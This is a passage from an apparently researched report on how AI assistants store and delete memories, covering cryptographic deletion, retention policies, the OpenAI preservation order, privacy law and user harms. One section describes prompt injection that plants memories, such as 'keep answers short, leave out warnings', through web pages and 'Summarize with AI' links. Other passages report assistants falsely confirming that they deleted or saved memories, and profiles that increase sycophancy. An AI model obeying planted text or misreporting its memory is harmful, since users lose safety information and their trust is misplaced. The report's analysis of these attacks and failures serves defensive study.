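### An attack on 71 forgotten secrets

To test Linera, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write the memory for ten long conversations that contained 71 planted secrets. They then deleted the messages with the secrets and gave a simulated attacker all the files and the current keys. The attacker searched the readable records and the raw bytes, compared stored embeddings with decoys, and looked for surviving memories that mentioned a secret's topic.

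| Method | Secrets recovered, of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| One key per object | 67 |
| Linera, with only the three most similar items in the prompt as parents | 13 |
| Linera, with everything in the prompt as parents | 0 |

When each object had its own key, every leak came from a memory the model had written, so encryption barely helped without lineage. The 13 leaks in the third row revealed only the secret's topic, and they happened because the model had used a message that the similarity rule did not list as a parent. The zero in the last row follows from the design if the lineage is complete, so it mainly confirms that the software does what the proof describes.

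### How many other memories a deletion removes

The rule that produces the zero also makes Linera delete memories unrelated to the secret. If Alice's door code was in the prompt when the model wrote a note that she likes jazz, deleting the code also locks that note.

Ameur and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts the loss. Let f be the number of original messages behind a memory, including those behind any summary in its prompt. The memory survives only if all of them do. If users delete a random share p of messages, each one survives with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the memory survives is

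**(1 − p)^f**

Suppose users delete 1% of messages. With f = 130, a memory survives with probability 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so the system loses about 73% of such memories. With f = 4, it loses about 4%.

In the test with Qwen2.5-7B, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the memories written from whole sessions. The formula gives 84% for the average f of 181.5. Using the average inflates the estimate because memories from early in a conversation derive from few messages and usually survive. Applying the formula to each memory and averaging the results gives 77.2%, which is much closer to the measured 73.0%.

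Real users don't delete messages at random. When someone deletes a whole chat, many of the deleted messages contributed to the same memories, so that person would probably lose fewer memories than the formula predicts. Even so, deleting a single message removed 58 memories on average in a smaller test, where conversations averaged about 190 memories each.

The loss was even greater in mem0, which shows the model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. Ameur and colleagues added Linera to mem0 with about 140 lines of code. In a 60-message run, forgetting the secrets left only 3 of 130 memories. A background process that reads months of chats, as ChatGPT's does, could have a very large f and lose nearly everything after a few deletions.

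### Rewriting lost memories and using short windows

The first remedy is re-derivation, in which the same model writes the lost memories again from the messages and memories that survive the deletion. The note about jazz comes back if Alice's message about jazz is still there. The guarantee still holds because all the parents of the new memories survived the deletion.

The second remedy is to write memories from short windows, such as four consecutive messages, without showing the model earlier summaries. This reduced the average f from 181.5 to 3.8, and deleting 1% of messages then removed 3.8% of memories.

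Ameur and colleagues tested both remedies by having the model answer questions from its memories alone. They counted only questions whose supporting messages remained. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Memories written from | Nothing deleted | 1% deleted | 1% deleted, then rewritten | 10% deleted | 10% deleted, then rewritten |
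| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sessions | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 2.0 | 27.3 |
| Four-message windows | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Re-derivation restored the scores in every case. For whole sessions with 1% of messages deleted, it required summarizing 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. It works only if the product keeps the original messages, so a system that discards chats after extracting facts could not use it.

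Short windows gave higher scores in these tests even before any deletion, but that may not hold for commercial assistants. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters and, when summarizing long sessions, probably lost many details that a stronger model might keep. A model that sees four messages at a time also can't notice a change that happens over weeks, such as a user gradually giving up meat. Developers could use short windows for most memories and accept that the few broader ones will need rewriting more often.

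The encryption itself is fast. In tests with up to a million stored items, a deletion took 7 to 60 milliseconds, depending mainly on how many descendants the deleted message had.

### What destroying the keys can't reach

If Alice mentioned her door code in two messages and deletes one, Linera leaves the other readable, along with any memories made from it. It can't reach copies that left the system before the deletion, such as an email to a guest or a prompt in a separate log. It also doesn't change the weights of a model trained on her chats. A tool that reads memory without going through Linera can create derived memories with no recorded parents. The list of parents stays readable after a deletion, so someone who steals the files can see that a deleted item existed and how many memories came from it, though not what it contained.

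Backups are safe only if they don't include the old master key. The proof assumes that the attacker never saw the master key from before the deletion. If last night's backup contains that key, anyone who restores the backup can read Alice's message again. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the master key in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, while the encrypted data goes into ordinary backups.

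They also argue that an operator using Linera can show that no key anywhere can decrypt the forgotten message. This seems too strong, because an operator can show that the current master key doesn't open the message but can't prove that nobody copied the earlier one. Users also can't tell from outside whether a provider runs Linera. Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for trained models, where a company could claim to have removed someone's data while secretly keeping the original model. Linera protects users if their provider deletes honestly and is later hacked or forced to hand over its files, but not if the provider never meant to delete.

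### What a deletion receipt proves

Some systems give the user or an auditor a receipt, which is a signed or otherwise protected record that a deletion took place. Ameur and colleagues describe one called ForgetAgent (Singhal, 2026), which deletes information across several layers of an agent's memory and issues receipts, but relies on whoever runs the store to act honestly afterwards. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source system that checks its registered stores after a deletion before issuing a receipt. This receipt is better evidence than a status code because the system looked for the data after the delete command ran, but it doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines.

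The program that checks whether a memory was deleted should be separate from the one that deletes it. Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten mechanisms in their own software that were correctly built and connected but had no effect or could not be observed. One was meant to make less trusted memories fade sooner. The software ran it for every fact, but it changed nothing because it looked for a column in the wrong database table, and no error appeared. A delete function with a similar fault could issue receipts for years without deleting anything.

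Systems can protect their deletion records with a hash chain, in which every entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters or removes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the software can clear an old entry's encrypted contents without breaking the chain because it keeps the entry's fingerprint. An insider with full access could still rewrite the whole chain and recalculate every fingerprint. Detecting this requires a copy of the latest fingerprint from before the rewrite, held by someone outside the insider's control. Even an unaltered chain proves only that nobody changed the entries later, not that the recorded deletions happened.

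A receipt can also be accurate but prove less than a user would assume. Ramesh deleted exchanges from the memory that a model computes during a conversation, and an independent recalculation confirmed in all 32 checks that the software had made the specified edit. But an attack could distinguish some edited memories from ones that had never held the deleted exchange, because the model had computed later parts of the memory while that exchange was still there.

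Such proof may also go out of date. Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, gives an example in which a stored item has no weight, so removing it changes nothing. But after a new item arrives, the removed item would have had an effect if it were still stored. A certificate that the removal made no difference was therefore true only until the new item arrived.

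A good deletion receipt would list the stores the system checked, the time, the identifiers of every memory it removed or rebuilt, and the copies it did not check, with a date by which backups will expire. An auditor also needs to know whether the list of memories is complete, which depends on the lineage. Linera's encryption prevents someone with access only to the stored files from changing a memory's list of parents without making the memory unreadable, but it can't detect a parent list that was wrong when the software wrote it.

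The auditor can check for this by comparing what the model saw in a sample of prompts with the parents that the system recorded. If 300 randomly chosen links are all present, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are missing. But even 1% of missing links left 17.7% of affected items in use in the test by Zhao and colleagues. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 links with none missing. The sample should include every tool that can read memory, because one faulty tool may account for all the gaps. It is best to use invented conversations in test accounts, since keeping real users' prompts would preserve the messages they had asked to delete.

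## Data that providers keep after deletion and who can check it

OpenAI can still hold a deleted chat after ChatGPT loses access to it, either because OpenAI's policy allows time for removal or because a judge has ordered the company to keep it. Testers can't detect such a copy by questioning ChatGPT, which has no access to it.

The companies all list exceptions to deletion, and a surviving copy may fall under one of them, so a tester has to know the exceptions before calling it a failure.

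### Retention periods and exceptions

The table gives the periods in the companies' published policies. The first row follows OpenAI's page on chat retention.

| Provider | Usual time to remove a deleted chat | What the provider may keep longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Chats it has already de-identified; chats it needs for security or legal duties |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking its rules, up to two years, and the safety scores on them, up to seven; feedback, five years |
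| Google | About two months, and up to six for backups | Gemini chats that human reviewers have seen, up to three years |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Depends on the employer's settings | Anything under the employer's retention policy or a legal hold |

At work, the employer may decide whether deleted chats are kept. After an employee deletes a Copilot chat and can no longer see it, an administrator can still find it in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox.

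Saved memories have a period of their own. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted ones for up to 30 days.

The exception for de-identified chats has no time limit, and it is unclear how much privacy de-identification provides. In December 2025, while resisting an order to hand over chats, OpenAI told a court in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the process was "not designed to remove information that is private but non-identifying". A chat about living with an illness could therefore still mention the illness after the user's name is removed. OpenAI tells the public in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the process is intended to remove or mask identifying details "and other private information", which is difficult to reconcile with the filing. The filing is probably the safer guide because it rests on two sworn declarations, although OpenAI may prepare chats for training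 differently.

When a user turns Memory off, ChatGPT can still use context for limited safety and security purposes in what OpenAI calls rare, high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*, it may also draw on earlier conversations for these purposes in temporary chats. Someone who had written about suicide could get a more careful answer in a chat that is supposed to use no memory. That may well be the right design, but it means turning Memory off doesn't completely separate conversations. A tester who plants a mental-health crisis could also mistake the safety feature for a broken memory switch, so a neutral detail, such as a choir's name, is a better choice for that test.

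### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest known exception to ChatGPT's deletion promise came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein's court in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers object to OpenAI training on their articles and say that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for people who haven't paid. Evidence of such reproduction would be in the chat logs.

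In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation, but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no answer, and the publishers had told her that the number of deleted chats was significant. Her *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

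Wang's main concern was sampling. Nobody can read tens of billions of chats, so the parties expected to study a sample, and OpenAI's argument depended on the deleted chats being much like the ones it kept. Three days later, in a further *Order* (2025) denying reconsideration, Wang described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If enough people did that, the sample would lack the chats the case was about.

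OpenAI (2025) filed an objection on 3 June, saying the publishers had no evidence that ordinary users read articles this way, or that those who did deleted more of their chats. It said that preserving everything would take months of engineering and override the choices of people who had confided their finances, relationships and business secrets. OpenAI also argued that the reasoning made little sense for the API, which developers use to build on its models, because API customers can't select particular logs to delete.

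OpenAI added that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims, but the remaining 0.006% could be up to 600,000 chats in every ten billion. The lack of evidence was the stronger objection, since the parties could measure whether deleted chats differ from retained ones. OpenAI had proposed a way to do this, and Wang endorsed the proposal at a hearing on 27 May but left the order in force in the meantime.

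Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), the judge considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. The court therefore suspended deletion for nearly everyone on a consumer plan because of a plausible suspicion about a few users.

Exemptions from the order depended on the type of contract. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans as affected, along with most API customers. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or businesses with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts and replies. The order's wording covered temporary chats, since OpenAI would otherwise have deleted them.

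OpenAI said it stored the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. The order did not require ChatGPT to keep using them. A tester who deleted a canary that summer could have found no trace of it in ChatGPT's responses while the order still required OpenAI to keep the chat containing it.

### What OpenAI still holds from 2025

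OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the publishers and OpenAI agreed on in October. OpenAI must keep what it had already set aside, except chats from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exception depends on where the request was made, so it may not cover chats a Parisian had on a trip to New York. OpenAI must also keep preserving data from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, most of them little-known news sites, wherever the user is.

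OpenAI says the retained data is from April–September 2025. The April start presumably reflects the 30-day period, because chats deleted in mid-April were still awaiting removal when the order arrived. The agreement sets no date for destroying the data, so OpenAI probably still has ChatGPT conversations that people in the United States deleted in, for example, July 2025.

OpenAI has said it is not giving this set to the publishers. They received a separate sample of 20 million de-identified chats. OpenAI had suggested that number, then tried to produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this because chats that reproduce no articles still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, according to National Law Review. Stein affirmed the ruling in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before the company introduced a filter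 against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The dispute has since turned to whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In a request for sanctions filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI continued to delete data. They say that more than a million of the chats chosen for the 20 million sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI substituted others. Wang had said in February that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI responded to the sanctions request in August, which MLex reported under the headline *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

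The publishers' lawyers, who had sworn testimony and internal figures that users will not see, accuse OpenAI of deleting too much. If they are right, a great many deleted chats were removed from the logs. But this account comes from OpenAI's opponents, and many of its numbers are redacted.

The News Plaintiffs also describe copies that most users wouldn't know about. OpenAI keeps logs in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting them or compressing them for long-term storage. Its lawyers told the court that even material marked for deletion stays for those 30 days "so that we can go back". OpenAI also held copies of 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which it says came from the same logs as the sample. The policy's exception for de-identified chats would let OpenAI keep these copies even if users later deleted the originals.

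The case remains open. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, Hendrix reports. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to the end of October, lists no ruling on sanctions, though the company has little reason to publicise an unfavourable one.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. Four are most relevant to an assistant: the company no longer needs the data, the user has withdrawn the consent the company relied on, the user objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue, and the processing was unlawful. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

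A company can refuse to delete data to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, public health, certain research and archiving, or legal claims. Each exception covers only the use that requires the data, so needing a chat as evidence doesn't entitle a company to keep personalizing answers with it.

The legal obligation must also come from EU or national law, so an order from a court in New York does not qualify by itself. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims instead, but it is doubtful that this exception covers the deleted chats of millions of Europeans who had no part in the lawsuit. The 2025 agreement made the question less pressing by releasing European data from the court's order.

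The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including a memory that an assistant derives from chats, such as "Is vegetarian". It does not cover anonymous data, but removing a name doesn't make a chat anonymous if someone could still reasonably work out who wrote it, and long conversations often contain clues to the writer's identity. A chat that a company calls de-identified may therefore still be personal data.

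The California Consumer Privacy Act gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, with a possible extension of another 45. The business can keep data it needs for security, error repair, some research, legal obligations, and internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect. That last exception could cover a lot of data in a product designed to remember. Under the state's regulations, a business can also comply by de-identifying the data, and can delay deleting data from a backup until it restores or uses that backup.

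California's deletion right applies to information a business collected *from* the consumer, so it may not cover what an assistant infers about her. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she eats no meat and is always tired, and it notes that she may be anaemic, which she never told it. California treats such inferences as personal information and lets people ask to see them, but it is less clear that people can have them deleted. Since 2025 the law has also recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which might bring some trained models within its scope. It doesn't specify how a company should remove a single chat from a model's weights.

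Neither law defines erasure by how an assistant behaves. A company could pass the three-account test and still break the law by keeping a log without a valid reason. In California, a company might also fail the test while complying with the law, if it deletes everything the user typed but keeps an inference that still shapes the answers.

### How regulators have examined deletion

The closest precedent is a case against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and of undermining parents' deletion requests. According to the complaint, when parents deleted a recording, Amazon removed the audio but for a long time kept the transcript. The complaint also alleged that Amazon kept users' location data after they had asked the company to delete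 it.

The transcripts are a clear case of source deletion. A parent who looked for the recording would have found it gone. The FTC could investigate further because it can demand a company's internal documents. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and not to use data covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products. It denied breaking the law, and no court tested the evidence because the case ended in a settlement.

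Regulators can also order remedies that users can't get through a product's controls. The FTC alleged that the photo app Ever had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts but kept them. A 2021 settlement required its developer, Everalbum, to delete the pictures and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Deleting the whole model avoids the problem of removing one person's data from the weights, but a regulator would presumably be much more reluctant to order this for a model with a billion users.

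In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, launched a joint review of the right to erasure with 32 authorities. The authorities asked organizations in various sectors how they handle erasure requests and apply the exceptions, some through formal investigations and others through fact-finding. Such a review is good at finding companies with no proper procedure. But organizations can only report what they believe their systems do, so the review would find retained data like Alexa's transcripts or mem0's history table only if someone inside had noticed it or an inspector searched the databases.

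### What each check can see

Users, auditors and regulators have different access, and so do opponents in a lawsuit.

| Check | What it can see | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data export | Records still attached to the account | Logs, backups, de-identified copies and data under a legal hold |
| Legal access request | In principle, all personal data that the company can link to the user | Copies the company can't link to the user, doesn't search for or may lawfully withhold |
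| Independent audit | Databases, backups, code and planted test records | Systems outside the agreed scope; later changes |
| Regulator's inspection | Internal documents, systems and staff accounts, under legal compulsion | Anything the inspector doesn't ask about; faults that arise between inspections |
| Evidence in a lawsuit | Sworn testimony and internal data | Matters irrelevant to the dispute; the public may not see sealed material |

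The export is the easiest to obtain. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* recommends it to users with missing conversations as a way to confirm which chats are still stored in the account. A tester who has planted the Tamarind Larks, the invented choir, can request one export before deletion and another afterwards. If the first export contains the chat but no memory summary, the absence of a summary from the second is not evidence that it was deleted. Even if the choir's name is missing from the second export, this shows only that the account no longer holds the name.

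An access request under Article 15 of the GDPR should return more than a company's export tool does, because it covers the personal data the company holds. The user can also ask why the company keeps the data, who has received it and how long it will be kept. To test deletion, the tester should wait until the stated removal period has passed, then ask for everything, naming categories such as logs, inferences, safety records and data under a legal hold. The request shouldn't mention the choir, because that would give the company a new record of it. OpenAI's stated removal period is 30 days and the deadline for a reply is one month, so the test takes about two months, or four if the company uses its full extension.

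The weak point is the company's own search. In the New York Times case, OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of chat logs for particular content, and the News Plaintiffs now say this was untrue. Searching by account should be easier than searching by content, but it won't find copies that are no longer linked to the account. If the company replies that it holds nothing, the user can't verify that, but the reply is still useful because it is a specific written claim that a regulator can check. The company could get into trouble if the claim is false.

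An independent auditor can look for the copies directly, within limits the company usually agrees to in advance. In its 2025 objection, OpenAI cited SOC 2 Type 2 compliance as one of the protections for API customers. For SOC 2 Type 2, an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The company describes these controls itself, and they may not cover whether a deleted chat is removed from every summary and index, so the examination alone provides little evidence about assistant memory.

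In a more useful audit, the auditor would open ordinary accounts without telling the engineers which ones, plant a different canary in each and delete the canaries with the public controls. After the deadline, the auditor would search the databases, logs and restored backups for them. This audit needs as many accounts as a test from outside, and its result covers only the systems searched. The auditor is less likely to miss a forgotten store of transcripts by choosing those systems from the company's data-flow records and server inventory rather than from a list drawn up for the audit.

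## Whether wrong beliefs about memory cause harm

A leftover copy of a deleted chat is a fault, but it may not have hurt anyone. A mistaken belief about memory causes harm only if a user acts on it, the assistant reveals, uses or lacks some information as a result, and someone ends up worse off. No published study seems to follow anyone through all of these steps, and most measure only what the assistant does.

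Users can be wrong in opposite ways, and the evidence is uneven for both.

| Step | User thinks the assistant has forgotten | User thinks the assistant remembers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Found in interviews and surveys | Found in interviews; suggested by some chat logs |
| Action | Says more, or leaves memories in place: plausible, but not tied to the belief | Leaves out an allergy or a past crisis: apparently unstudied |
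| What the assistant does | Reveals old information or lets it shape advice: measured | Lacks the fact: measured in research systems |
| Harm to a person | Plausible | Plausible |

### Health details that stay in memory

Someone who thinks a chat disappears when she closes it may describe her symptoms more freely. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, measured how much health information people give ChatGPT and how much of it enters memory. They used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information. In 3.6% it was highly sensitive, such as a stigmatized condition or the name of a clinic.

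For 766 of these people, the data also included 7,051 saved memories. The model classed 41% of them as health disclosures. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of all the entries without an explicit request, which is close to what Dash and colleagues found among mostly European donors. One entry recorded treatment for opioid addiction. Another noted a persistent cough and a low fever, which had presumably gone long before the entry did. (The researchers changed details in these examples to protect the donors.)

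The 41% figure is probably too high. The same model gave 82% of the entries its lowest risk score, which its instructions define as meaning no personal health data. Most of the supposed health disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation, which may explain the mismatch. The instructions also told the model to assume that any symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so it could have counted a nurse's question about a patient as a disclosure of the nurse's own health.

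Zaman and Hoque's figures don't support their claim that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately retains high-risk information. The share of highly sensitive items was about 3.6% in both memory and the conversations. Among health disclosures, symptoms made up 16% in conversations but 4% in memory, and stigmatized conditions made up 8% in conversations but 5% in memory. Memory still held 256 highly sensitive entries, and ChatGPT had probably saved nearly all of them without being asked.

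These findings show exposure rather than harm. Donors weren't asked whether they knew about the entries or whether anyone else had seen them. The study also covers only the older saved memories, because the exports don't appear to include the newer memory summary.

### Shared accounts

Wrong beliefs about memory can cause harm most directly when someone else uses the account. Suppose a family shares one ChatGPT login, and the daughter asks about contraception and then deletes the chat. If a saved memory survives, her father could learn of her question from ChatGPT's answer when he asks about family health insurance. Tests have found such leaks, but nobody seems to have counted how often they reach another person on a shared account. Zaman and Hoque mention shared family devices as a risk but offer no data on them.

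Sharing can also make the advice worse. In tests on medical dialogues, *MedGraph* (2026) found that other memory systems often retrieved health facts about the wrong person, partly because their records had no label showing whom a fact was about. An assistant that confuses two family members could needlessly warn one about the other's allergy or, more seriously, apply one person's safe dose to the other.

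### Old facts and opinions that shape advice

In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), people who use AI companions described the AI treating outdated facts as current. One companion treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. In a role-play where two years had passed and a student's grades had improved, the AI went back to treating the character as a weak student. These errors are irritating, but the same fault matters more in medicine. In one *MedGraph* example, a memory system retrieved a patient's earlier use of ibuprofen and the order to stop taking it as separate entries, without showing which was current.

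Stored information can also make a model too agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to make a model agree when it should object, each suited to an invented user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the match between the user and the message caused the increase, rather than the extra text. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase shrank to 2 to 4 points.

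Those users were invented and the messages were chosen to cause trouble, so the 7 points are weak evidence about ordinary use. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, made memory profiles from the chats, and asked five models for personal advice with and without the profiles. With the profiles, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Memory therefore doesn't necessarily make answers overly agreeable, and results from one model can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

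Part of the problem is what memory software leaves out. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used invented users who expressed a mistaken view in one conversation and later asked a related question. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without context, it switched to the user's mistaken view 6% of the time when it could read the whole earlier chat, and 41% of the time when it saw only the memories that Mem0 had extracted from that chat. On science and medical questions the rates were much lower, 1.1% and 3.5%.

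In another comparison on moral questions, the rate with Mem0 was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view in the earlier chat (44%) or challenged it (42%). Mem0 had apparently stored the user's view and dropped the assistant's reply. The rate fell to 7% if the user had admitted the mistake. This suggests that deleting a chat in which the assistant corrected the user could remove the correction while leaving her mistaken opinion in memory, though nobody has tested this.

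The most harmful effect may be that the assistant leaves out important information. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), five models answered questions about 100 everyday decisions, such as where to put a generator out of the rain when memory says that the user has an attached garage. With neutral memory, 4% to 16% of answers left out something critical, such as the danger of carbon monoxide. Adding one line to memory saying that the user prefers short, simple answers raised this range to 12% to 64%. Of the incomplete answers, 78% to 96% gave no sign that anything was missing.

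A user in a hurry might use that line once and expect it to apply only to that chat. A short answer can still be safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the test, once fitted the warning about the generator's distance from the house into 23 words. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were the least affected.

These studies measured the assistants' answers, not what people did with them. A profile changes the answer whether or not the user knows about it, but a false belief about memory keeps the user from noticing. Someone who knows that an old preference is still active can delete it or ask for the full answer, while someone who thinks it ended with the chat will probably take the short answer as complete.

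### Instructions that other people plant

A memory may also come from somebody other than the user. When a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, the prompt includes the page's text as well as the request. If the page contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants, the model may treat it as something the user wants and, if the product lets the model write memories, save it. Later chats then include the planted text as information about the user.

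Cahyono tested this with a local news article containing one such line, which said to keep answers short and leave out warnings. Each model summarized the article and then wrote notes about the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro recorded the line as the user's preference every time. In a new session, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed something critical, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. When asked about the generator, Gemini replied only "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the preference. GPT-6 Luna sometimes noted that the user liked brevity but never that the user wanted no warnings, and its later answers didn't get worse.

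The models wrote their notes in response to a generic prompt, so these rates don't show how often a product such as the Gemini app would save such a line. Commercial products have extra defences. Microsoft (2026) says that Microsoft 365 Copilot screens content for malicious instructions before saving it and checks whether an explicit change to memory fits what the user asked for.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email over 60 days. They came from 31 real companies, some of which sold health or financial services. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened an assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft doesn't say how many worked. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a business that loses its reserves on a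 cryptocurrency its assistant had learned to favour.

Such an attack is harder to trace when it takes effect after a delay. The June post describes a hypothetical case, based on reports from outside researchers, in which a user opens a shared document containing a hidden instruction and nothing happens. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instruction, and the assistant writes the attacker's text into its memory. By then, the user has little reason to connect the assistant's behaviour with the document.

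Deleting the document or the chat may leave the planted memory in place. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and remove any they don't remember creating. This advice is sensible, but it works poorly when the assistant saves most memories without being asked, because users won't remember creating almost any of them. It works even less well when the product shows only a summary, which may be incomplete. A planted preference can also look ordinary, and few people would suspect an entry saying they like short answers. The entry can affect every relevant answer until the user finds and deletes it or resets the memory.

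Users can roughly check whether stored information is affecting an answer by asking an important question twice, once normally and once in a chat that uses no memory, such as ChatGPT's "Unpersonalized" temporary chat. If a warning appears only in the chat without memory, and repeating the comparison gives the same result, something stored is probably suppressing the warning.

### Counting on a memory that isn't there

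Users can also make the opposite mistake and assume that the assistant has information it has lost or never stored. A user who mentioned a penicillin allergy in spring may ask in autumn what to take for a sinus infection and think she doesn't need to mention the allergy again. But the assistant might not have that information because it never saved it, she has since turned memory off, or she is in a temporary chat.

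Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested this with assistants that run on the user's own device. These assistants have limited memory, so they compress the record of a conversation by discarding parts that seem unimportant. In 100 invented conversations, users mentioned facts such as an allergy in passing, among requests about weather and shopping lists. The model recalled the facts 97% of the time with the full record, but only 0% to 1% of the time when it kept a fifth of it. Keeping four fifths brought recall back to nearly 97% but saved little memory.

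In 99% of the failures, the model asked the user for the missing fact instead of inventing it. This makes the loss far less dangerous, because the user can supply the fact. The main test used a model with 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT or Claude would behave. *MedGraph* also found that other memory systems often missed a safety fact when a question depended on an allergy or a drug interaction. A model might then give advice without asking the user, because it had no sign that a fact was missing.

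There is much less evidence that people rely on such memories. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined requests for coding help made in 2023 and 2024 to a chatbot that couldn't see earlier conversations. Some users referred to previous sessions anyway. The chatbot often corrected them but sometimes responded as if it could see those sessions. The researchers warn that such requests are only indirect evidence of what users believe, since a user may be testing what the chatbot can do.

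No study seems to have examined whether people depend on an assistant to remember a medical condition, a safety limit or an earlier suicidal crisis. The suicidal crisis is the most worrying case. Someone who told ChatGPT about one might later write only "it's happening again", expecting it to know what they mean. Without the earlier conversation, ChatGPT could miss the danger, though it could also simply ask what is happening.

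### False statements about memory

An assistant can create either mistake by describing its own memory wrongly. The model may reply that it has forgotten something, but this is true only if the product also deleted the record. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* gives two examples, which are too few to show how often this happens. One user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. Another asked Copilot to remove sensitive information. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the information, and the item disappeared from the saved memories, but Copilot referred to it again later because the chat history still contained it. Ohrimenko reported the behaviour to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

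Falsely confirming a deletion is arguably worse than simply failing to delete, because it gives the user a reason to stop looking. Jarin and her colleagues found that Gemini also gave false confirmations of saving. These could cause the opposite mistake, since a user who believed them would expect to rely on details that had not been saved.

Assistants can also make up past events. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* had to correct a romantic history that the AI had invented for a fictional character. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for a related failure by asking about plausible but false memories to see whether the model accepts them. Anyone can try this on a live assistant by asking about a conversation that didn't take place. If the assistant claims to remember it, there is little reason to trust its other statements about its memory.

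### Trust after a failure, and whether notices help

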